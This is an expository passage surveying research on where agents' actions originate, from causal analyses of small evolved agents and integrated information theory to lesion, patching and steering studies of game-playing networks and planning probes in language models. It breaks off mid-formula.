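In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) applied the method to simulated agents with at most eight nodes, each on or off. Two nodes were sensors, two were motors, and the rest were hidden nodes, which could store information between steps. The agent moved left or right along the bottom of a grid 35 squares wide and 16 high while a block fell diagonally towards it. The agent had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. A sensor was on only when the block was directly above it.

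Nobody designed the agents' networks. Each run began with 100 agents with random genomes, and the more successful agents were more likely to be copied, with random mutations, into the next generation. The researchers evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Sensors | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Runs reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
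| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

All the agents needed some memory, because the sensors' current state could not show which way a block was moving. Baseline agents had a sensor at each end, with one square between them. They could distinguish blocks of size 1 and size 3 in a single step, because only the larger block could cover both sensors at once. Agents with one sensor had to combine readings from several steps. Agents with the hard task also had to do this, because blocks of size 3 and size 4 could each cover both sensors.

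### Tracing a move backwards

In one trial, an agent moved right at step 15, which required motor M1 to be off and motor M2 to be on. Sensor S2 and hidden node D together caused M1 to be off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. S2 and hidden nodes B and C caused M2 to be on, with a strength of 0.415 bits. These three nodes also caused the joint state of the motors, with another 0.415 bits. Sensor S1 was connected to both motors but was not a cause of this move.

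To measure how far a move came from within, Juel and colleagues divided the strength of each cause equally among its nodes and added up the hidden nodes' share. For this move, the hidden nodes' share is

(1/2 × 1.415) + (2/3 × 0.415) + (2/3 × 0.415) ≈ 1.26 bits

This is about 56% of the total of 2.245 bits. The equal division is somewhat arbitrary, because the strength belongs to the nodes jointly.

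At step 32 the same agent made the same move, but this time one of the causes was that S1 was off. Someone who knew only the agent's wiring and behaviour could not have discovered this, and averaging over all its moves to the right would have hidden the difference.

The researchers then traced the causes further back. They took all the nodes that had helped cause the motors' states, found what had caused those nodes' states one step earlier, and repeated this for up to 15 steps. They stopped sooner if only sensors remained, since the falling block determines the sensors' states.

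### Why losing a sensor made actions more internal

In the 11 one-sensor agents that had learned the task well, hidden nodes had a larger share of the causal strength than in baseline agents, both among the direct causes and along the whole chain. The one-sensor agents had to remember earlier readings to make up for the missing sensor, so their moves depended more on hidden nodes.

The hard task also required more memory, and it produced longer and more complex causal chains than the baseline task. But the hidden nodes' share of causal strength was no higher than in baseline agents. Juel and colleagues suggest that these agents had to respond to more kinds of block with the same few movements, so the right move depended more on context. More nodes, both sensors and hidden nodes, were direct causes of each move. Over the whole chain, both kinds of node contributed more strength than in baseline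 agents, so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

Part of the one-sensor result may be due to the higher proportion of hidden nodes in those agents. Excluding motors, one-sensor agents have four hidden nodes out of five, while the other agents have four out of six. If every node contributed equally, the hidden share would be 80% in one-sensor agents and 67% in the others, even if they all used their memory in the same way. A fairer comparison would adjust for this difference.

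Here, "from within" means that an action depended on information the agent had stored. Some of that information had come from outside, since the networks were deterministic and their hidden nodes' states depended entirely on the starting state and earlier sensor readings. The result does not show that one-sensor agents had more control over their actions. Someone crossing a familiar room in the dark relies more on memory than someone crossing it with the light on, but she has no more control over her steps.

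### Larger networks and longer chains

The method quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. In these agents, six nodes can cause a motor's state, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible earlier states and 63 possible sets of causes. With 300 such nodes, both numbers would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Mathematics can sometimes replace the search. *What caused what?* proves that if a simple model neuron turns on whenever at least k of its inputs are on, the cause of its turning on is always a set of exactly k active inputs. But if five inputs are on and three are enough, any of the ten possible sets of three could be the cause, and the method doesn't choose between them. A real neuron with thousands of inputs would presumably have far more candidates.

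Another option is to describe the network more coarsely. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) compares describing an agent by its smallest elements with describing it by larger units made up of them. The coarser description scored higher on integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole. *Robot pouring*, a study of why a robot spills what it pours, defines variables for the task and uses neural networks to estimate the causal probabilities. It uses a different definition of actual causation, a probabilistic extension of Halpern and Pearl's. This approach makes a practical problem manageable, but the answer again depends on which variables are chosen.

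Tracing causes over many steps raises the problem of transitivity again, because a cause of a cause may not be a cause of the action. One can calculate directly how the final state depends on a much earlier one, but that ignores what actually happened in between. Juel and colleagues leave the problem unresolved, so their 15-step chains are better evidence of how long information stayed in the network than of where a move began.

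The result also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the agent. Juel and colleagues drew it around the eight nodes in advance. If they had counted the falling block as part of the system, the block's position would have been an internal cause. They suggest that a proper definition of an agent should require boundaries that the system itself maintains, and that integrated information could help find them.

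Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, doubt that tracing causes at a single level can identify a definite initiator, because they argue that the search either becomes circular or goes back forever. They propose instead that states such as beliefs and desires follow their own laws at a higher level and set targets for feedback loops, which change the physical state of the body. This would give an action a starting point, but the brain presumably stores those beliefs and desires physically. If so, a complete description of the lower level would include them, and the search for causes could continue there.

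They also warn against confusing information with causation. The warning applies less to α than to measures based only on recordings, because α depends on how the network would respond if someone set its units to each possible state.

### A theory in which only conscious systems truly cause

The principles behind α come from integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness. One can use α without accepting the theory, and the AND gate calculation does not involve consciousness. But *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) uses the theory to make a much stronger claim about which things can cause actions.

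The theory measures how much a system's current state specifies about its own previous and next states, beyond what its parts specify separately. Two lamps with separate switches have no integrated information as a pair, because treating them separately loses nothing. According to the theory, where sets of units overlap, only the set with the most integrated information is conscious, and only such a set exists "for itself". It holds that rocks, bodies and most machines exist only from the point of view of a conscious observer.

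Tononi and colleagues add that only what exists for itself can truly cause anything. On their view, when a woman raises her hand to ask a question, her conscious decision truly causes the movement. If a burst of activity in her spinal cord raises her hand during dreamless sleep, the movement has a cause only in a weaker, "extrinsic" sense. They also hold that the neurons underlying her experience do not exist for themselves in addition to it, so her decision excludes them as causes of the movement. This reverses Kim's argument, in which the neurons exclude the intention as a cause.

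On this account, exercising free will requires a person to be conscious, imagine alternatives, consider reasons, decide, and control the action that follows. Someone driving down an empty highway, absorbed in music, is conscious but is not exercising free will. Even if a computer could perfectly predict which charity a person would choose, her choice would still be free as long as her reasons caused it.

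The woman at the table may not meet this standard, since she has little reason to press now instead of a second later. The theory also places the main conscious system mostly towards the back of the cortex and leaves out deep structures such as the basal ganglia. If a process in one of those structures determined when she pressed, and she could not control it, its influence would count as extrinsic even though it came from inside her head.

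Interventionists would reject the restriction to conscious causes. If moving a rock would have prevented a car from being crushed, they would say the rock caused the damage, whether or not it exists for itself. Tononi and colleagues allow for this by calling the rock an extrinsic cause, so part of the disagreement is about the word "cause". Their more substantial proposal is that an action belongs to an agent when the causal process leading to it begins inside a conscious system. They say the method for analysing such processes is still in development, so it cannot yet show where one begins.

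### Would a computer cause anything?

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compared a small network with a simple computer that simulated it. According to Tononi and colleagues, the network had four logic gates and the computer had 117. The two did the same thing, but the four gates formed a single integrated system, while the computer as a whole had no integrated information. Small parts of the computer, such as the clock and the memory registers, had some, but their causal structure would have been the same whatever the computer was simulating.

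Tononi and colleagues conclude that computers as currently built cannot truly cause anything or be responsible for it, however intelligently they behave. By this standard, if the block-catching agents ran on ordinary computers, they did not truly cause their moves either. The analysis of their nodes would still be a correct account of extrinsic causes.

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious if its physical parts had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. On this view, consciousness depends on how the hardware is connected rather than on what the program does.

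Critics ask why the analysis should start with the hardware. Under the theory, researchers consider every way of dividing up a system and keep the one with the most integrated information. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's question of why this rule should exclude a conventional computer, since a description of what its program does might score highly. The theory's defenders answer that two physical systems can do the same thing without having the same causal structure.

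*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that treating the system as a collection of hardware units may already adopt an outsider's point of view. If only the system's own perspective matters, the analysis should begin with the system's own states and the transitions between them. This reply shows that the theory's conclusion about computers depends on the choice of units, which the theory's defenders need to justify. It doesn't show that a simulated agent would have a high score, or settle which units are right.

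Hoel, who helped develop α, argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) that many theories of consciousness, including ones based on causal structure, are either unfalsifiable or trivial.

The theory has some experimental support. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is more varied and spreads further in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, defend the theory against several criticisms but point out that this result is equally compatible with weaker versions of it.

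They also identify a more basic problem. The formula requires the probability of a system's next state given only its present state, but in typical models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones. The theory's measure is therefore not well defined for brains, and nobody has calculated it for any real physical system. The comparison between four gates and 117 is exact, but it concerns two idealised networks, and nobody can yet calculate whether a person's brain meets the theory's standard for truly causing an action.

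## Perturbation tests on machines that play games

An exhaustive search for causes is possible in an agent with eight nodes but not in one with thousands. In larger networks, researchers change a few parts at a time and see whether the behaviour changes, much as neuroscientists do with brains. They can also check their conclusions, because they can examine the rest of the machine. Four methods are common:

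| Method | What the researcher does | Nearest counterpart in brain research |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Switches off part of the network, usually by setting its activity or weights to zero | Damaging or silencing an area |
| Probing | Trains a simple classifier to read information from the network's activity | Decoding |
| Activation patching | Runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activity from one run into the other | No close counterpart |
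| Steering | Adds a chosen pattern to the activity to push the behaviour in a particular direction | Electrical stimulation |

Suppose a network steers a car left when shown one picture of a road and right when shown another. A researcher reruns it on the first picture but replaces one component's activity with its activity from the run on the second picture. If the car now turns right, that component carried information that caused the change in direction.

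*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) points out that probing can find information the network doesn't use to choose its action, because probing changes nothing in the network. The other three methods are interventions, but they can mislead too. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) warns that the conclusion drawn from patching can depend on what the researcher chooses to replace, what they replace it with and what they measure.

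### Removing transistors one at a time

The MOS 6502 and a nearly identical chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulation of it as though it were a brain. They treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour". They removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games would still start.

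Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to treat a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong as a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding numbers, that are not specific to any game. Similarly, a keyboard with a broken Z key can type "horse" but not "zebra", even though the Z key is not specific to that word.

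The test correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but this doesn't mean that a transistor is specialised for the game that needs it. The test also couldn't show why the chip runs Donkey Kong on one occasion and Pitfall on another, because that depends on the program the chip reads from external memory.

Jonas and Kording conclude that finding where a function is located, at any scale, is only an early step towards understanding it. They think lesions would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as a sum, but it is very hard to find a task that uses only one function of a brain. Other standard methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Granger analysis, which Findling and colleagues used on the mouse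 brain, found some real influences between parts of the chip but missed others.

A chip is unusually hard to study with lesions in one respect, because every program shares the same few parts. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised. In other respects the chip should be easier to study, because it has one type of transistor, behaves identically every time, and doesn't reorganise itself after damage the way a brain can.

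### Removing several units at once

Single lesions can also miss a part that matters, for example when another circuit takes over its function. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed units in combination from a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that had evolved to play Space Invaders (*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, 2022). The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a typical person.

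They divided the credit for the score by the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Imagine adding the units to an empty network one at a time, in some order, and recording how much each one improves the performance when it joins. A unit's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of units, R is one of the n! orders, S_R is the set of units before unit i in that order, and v is the performance when only the listed units are working.

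Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and either is enough to fire a laser. The performance is 1 if the laser fires and 0 if it doesn't. Single lesions would suggest that neither unit matters, because the other one still fires the laser. The Shapley value credits both:

| Order of adding | Improvement from A | Improvement from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

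Nineteen neurons can be lesioned in 524,288 combinations, and 51 connections in more than two quadrillion, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders.

In the Space Invaders network, removing neuron 0 together with all 11 of its connections did little harm, but cutting only the connection from the neuron back to itself did more harm than any other single cut. In the Shapley analysis, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, and its importance came from this connection. A connection that brought it input from another neuron, numbered −4, had a large negative Shapley value.

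The network's activity showed why. Neuron 0 produces the action "do nothing". Input from neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. When the researchers cut only the self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive and the agent kept choosing to do nothing. When they also cut the input from neuron −4, the score recovered. Someone who had cut only the self-connection might have thought it was the source of the agent's skill, when it only counteracted a harmful input. Neuroscientists have similarly found that in cats and people, a second brain injury can partly undo the effects of an earlier one.

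The Shapley value has its own limits as a guide to causes, partly because its average includes damaged networks that never normally play. The input from neuron −4 got a negative value because it harms performance when the self-connection is missing, but removing it from the intact network made no difference. The value also describes a unit's contribution to performance in general, so it can't identify the actual cause of one action. If circuit A triggered a press while circuit B was ready to trigger it, the two would get equal values, although only A caused that press.

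The value also does not show when a unit contributed, as *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* notes. This seriously limits its use for finding where an action began. It matters less for finding which parts of the brain a movement depends on, and *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 areas of the human brain.

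### A plan that researchers can read and change

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in component for predicting the results of moves. The paper examines whether the agent had learned to plan anyway, meaning that it formed and evaluated sequences of future moves and that these affected what it did next.

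The network has three layers, and it runs through them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from a square's 32 numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A probe computes a score for each answer k (up, down, left, right or never):

score = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers, wₖ is the list of weights the probe learned for answer k, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Other probes predicted the agent's own route in the same way. Probes that received only the board did much worse, so the network's activity contained information about future moves that was not easy to read from the board.

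The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths changed before the agent moved, for example when the initial path was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

To test whether the plan affected the moves, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They steered it by adding the probe's own weights to the activity at chosen squares:

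new g = g + wₖ

The researchers added the weights for "never" on squares along the short route, and the weights for the direction leading along the long route at its start. In the third layer, this made the agent take the long route and solve the level in 98.8% of cases, and made it push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random weights of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% figure varied greatly between sets of random weights, so some of the agent's detours may have come from disrupting the short route. Random disruption is a much less likely explanation for the box results.

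Bush and colleagues chose a route in advance, wrote it into the network and usually saw the agent follow it. Surgeons have obtained less specific results with electrodes, which could move a different part of the body from the one the patient had felt an urge to move. The agent's plan was therefore a cause of its moves, but it was spread over many squares, and the probes could read it about equally well in all three layers.

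### How the network chooses between two routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design in more detail and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. In many of them, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction, such as right. The researchers counted 59 channels as part of the plan. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37.

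They also tried to change the agent's next move by altering different parts of the network:

| What they altered | Success in changing the move |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Box paths, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Channels for the agent's own path | 53.2% |
| The agent's own path, using a probe | 20.7% |

The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. The channels for the agent's own path matter only when it isn't pushing a box, which partly explains their low score.

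The most effective channels are the ones nearest the output, which pass on a move that other channels have already determined. The best place to control an action is therefore often not where the action originates. Spinal motor neurons posed the same problem for Deery and Nahmias's definition of a source.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also follow how the network chose between paths. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and obstacles send a negative signal back along paths that won't work. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first, with similar activity. Connections between the channels made each path suppress the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one stayed active. When the researchers removed those connections, both paths stayed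 active. Cisek proposed a similar competition in the brain, but here the researchers could identify the connections that caused it.

The network chose "down" because training had left its weights slightly biased in that direction. This bias played the same role as noise in the accumulator model. It determined which of the two routes the agent took, but it had been there since training, so it wasn't an event that started the move. The events that led to the move began when the network received the picture of the board. Like a language model, the agent doesn't set the timing of its choices.

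### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a much larger network, with about 109 million weights in 15 layers. It belongs to Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines the network with a separate search through possible moves. They switched off the search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass, and tested whether it still took later moves into account.

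In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its choice of the knight's move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching. They made a small change to each board that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, so that the change was likely to matter only to a player that looked ahead. They then copied the network's activity on the altered board into its run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

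In the tenth layer, copying the activity on the square where the player's second move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move, an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The important square was the altered one in early layers, the later move's destination in middle layers, and the first move's destination in late layers.

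One component in the twelfth layer seemed to carry information from the later move's square to the first move's square. It has 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares, that control how much information passes between them. Setting only the number for these two squares to zero usually did more damage than setting all the others to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the damage was at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%.

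No brain experiment has been nearly this precise. One reason is that researchers can readily observe and change a network's internal states, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Jenner and colleagues also knew where to look, because the network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, as the Sokoban networks do. Neuroscientists have no such map of where the brain would store the next button press. Jenner and colleagues also knew the correct move in every puzzle.

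Cruz found that the effect extends, more weakly, to the player's fourth move. The network also compares alternatives. When two lines of play were about equally good, disrupting the activity for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other. Different components mattered in different kinds of position, so the component in the twelfth layer isn't a general centre for looking ahead. The patching shows that the activity on those squares affects the choice, but Cruz can't rule out that the network relies on sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

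### Finding the right move and playing another

Even a mechanism that finds the best move may not determine what the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the chess network's output stage to the activity of earlier layers to see which move the network would have made if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these were forced checkmates.

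The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, since patching the square of the later move had an unusually large effect and probes could decode that move. But late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and the right move was often a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safety had overridden the correct answer.

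The steering result supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. In a separate set of puzzles, the same steering also let the network solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer, so the steering must do more than remove an override. It may make the network play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles that reward sacrifices. Still, someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move.

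The chess network also seems to settle on its move late. Sandmann and colleagues found that its ranking of the possible moves had almost nothing in common with the final ranking until the last few layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced the influences on several candidate moves in a newer version of the network. Information flowed along parallel, widely distributed pathways and converged only gradually on the squares that each move would involve. Schurger and Uithol expected something similar in brains.

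*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similarly late point in a language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose moves on a board. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied activity from one board's run into the other's, at the position where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 pairs. Activity from an unrelated board changed the move in only 12, and copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The information that fixes the move therefore seems to reach the answer position between layers 21 and 25. The model could have worked out the move earlier at another position in the text, which a test at the answer position alone would not reveal.

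## Tracing decisions inside language models

The test of the board-game model covered several layers but only one position in the text. The location of a decision can mean either the layer of the network or the position in the text. A language model passes every token through the same stack of layers, and within a layer, components called attention heads can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Processing at the end of a question might therefore determine a word that the model writes a dozen tokens later.

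A decision may also originate in the random draw that picks each token. If "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 50%, the draw determines the answer, because no layer or position has already done so.

### How an attribution graph is built

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces decisions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in such a model typically respond to many unrelated things, so a map of influences between units would be unreadable. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas.

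Because the replacement is imperfect, the researchers add a correction for each prompt to account for the difference between the replacement's activity and the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. They then calculate how strongly each active feature directly raises or lowers later ones, discard the weak influences and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to one output token.

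For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

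Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are cases where the method succeeded. Even in those cases, the graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. It also can't explain why an attention head took information from one position instead of another, because the method treats the attention patterns as given.

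### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the best-known example, the model completed a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model had candidate rhymes in advance, rather than writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme at the end.

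Intervening at the newline changed how the next line ended. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. In one poem, activating a feature for "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, this kind of steering worked only at the newline token.

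The plan affected the words before "rabbit" as well as "rabbit" itself, just as the Sokoban agent's plan affected both its route and its destination. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".

The 70% figure shows that activity at the newline can control the ending, but it doesn't measure how often it normally does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the features they identified may have missed the plan. Since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, the model may not have committed to either. The activity resembles the competition between possible actions that Cisek describes.

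### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outsiders can't reproduce the result on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without the intervention.

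Steering the model towards a different rhyme also changed the words before it. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also gave the model only the second line, without its final word, to complete. It still supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading towards it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

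The steering result is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The only position where steering worked in every model was the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Making the network treat "pain" as "sick" would change the rhyme even if the model chose it only at the end of the second line, by looking back at that word. Steering at the newline, where Claude 3.5 Haiku stored its plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

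Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what the newline contains with what the model uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the newline. They then replaced the activity at one token, in all layers, with activity from a run on a line with a different final word, and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme:

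| Model | Replacing the last word | Replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. Control over the rhyme moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62, mostly through five attention heads. In the other models, the information at the newline had almost no effect on the rhyme, like a copy of a motor command that has no further effect on the movement. The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 67% and almost nothing is too large to be a sampling accident.

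Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built attribution graphs for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and shapes the words before it. The largest model passed a simple version of this test. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant", which led it to write "an" instead of "a". Suppressing such features made the model worse at choosing "an".

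In couplets, the same model did much less planning. It retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second. Steering the rhyme features changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' claim that all their models, including Qwen3, choose words that lead up to the rhyme. The two teams measured this differently, so weak planning might show up in one test and not the other. Either way, only some language models seem to choose a rhyme a whole line ahead.

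### Reading a choice before the reasoning begins

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a probe can read the answer before the reasoning starts, the model may already have decided.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this with two sets of requests that a model could answer with or without calling a tool, such as a weather service. They trained probes to predict the model's choice from the activity of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first token of reasoning. On the scale that Jeay-Bizot and colleagues used, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets. The score fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time.

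The cases without a tool call are a little like Jeay-Bizot and colleagues' trials without a movement, but those researchers made their two kinds of trial as similar as possible, whereas here the requests differed. A probe might detect that no available tool suits the request, which is a reason for a decision rather than the decision itself.

Before the model samples its first token, its activity depends only on the prompt, which also limits what any probe could find. If the same prompt leads to a tool call in six runs out of ten, the activity at this stage is identical in all ten, so a probe can't distinguish the six from the four. It can find only a tendency, like the slight bias that might explain Soon and colleagues' early brain signals.

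Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried to change the choice by adding or subtracting the average difference between the early activity in the two kinds of case. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A pattern from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect was not due to general disruption.

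This shows that the pattern can influence the choice. But the researchers kept adding the pattern while the model wrote its reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the early state determines the choice. A stricter test would change the activity only before the first token.

A simpler way to follow a choice is to interrupt the model and make it answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues did this after every sentence of reasoning in three Qwen3 models (*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, 2026). In the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to select a tool, the answer almost never changed in any of the models.

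The final answer can be harder to predict early in the reasoning when the question is harder. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, probes and forced answers could often predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

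Reasoning also seems to settle the next step for a GPT-OSS-20B agent that moves towards a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe of the model's internal activity identified the agent's next action with 41.5% accuracy before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% by chance. For sequences of five or more actions, activity from before the reasoning was more predictive than activity from after it. The agent may begin with a rough route and use the reasoning to choose the next move, much as a person with a distal intention still has to form a proximal one.

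In at least one case, the decision appears late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that must decide whether to intervene or hold back. Through most of the reasoning, a probe of the model's activity did little better than a classifier that used only the text. Near the end, the probe's score rose sharply to 0.976. When the researchers turned the reasoning off, the score was 0.997 at the point in the prompt where the reasoning would have begun. So the timing of a decision can depend on whether the model can reason first, and an early decision in one setting doesn't imply an early decision in the other.

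### Rerunning the reasoning from each sentence

Researchers can miss an important step in a model's reasoning if they test it by demanding an immediate answer. Suppose a model writes "I should check this another way" and corrects its mistake twenty sentences later. If it had to answer right after that remark, it would still give the wrong answer.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For every sentence in a chain of reasoning, they restarted the model 100 times just before the sentence and 100 times just after it, then compared the final answers from the two sets. From the first set, they counted only the runs in which the model replaced the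 sentence with something different in meaning.

The importance of a sentence is the difference between the two sets of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when a different sentence takes its place, and q(a) is the share when the original sentence stays. Suppose the model is right in 80% of runs with the sentence and 40% without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The importance is

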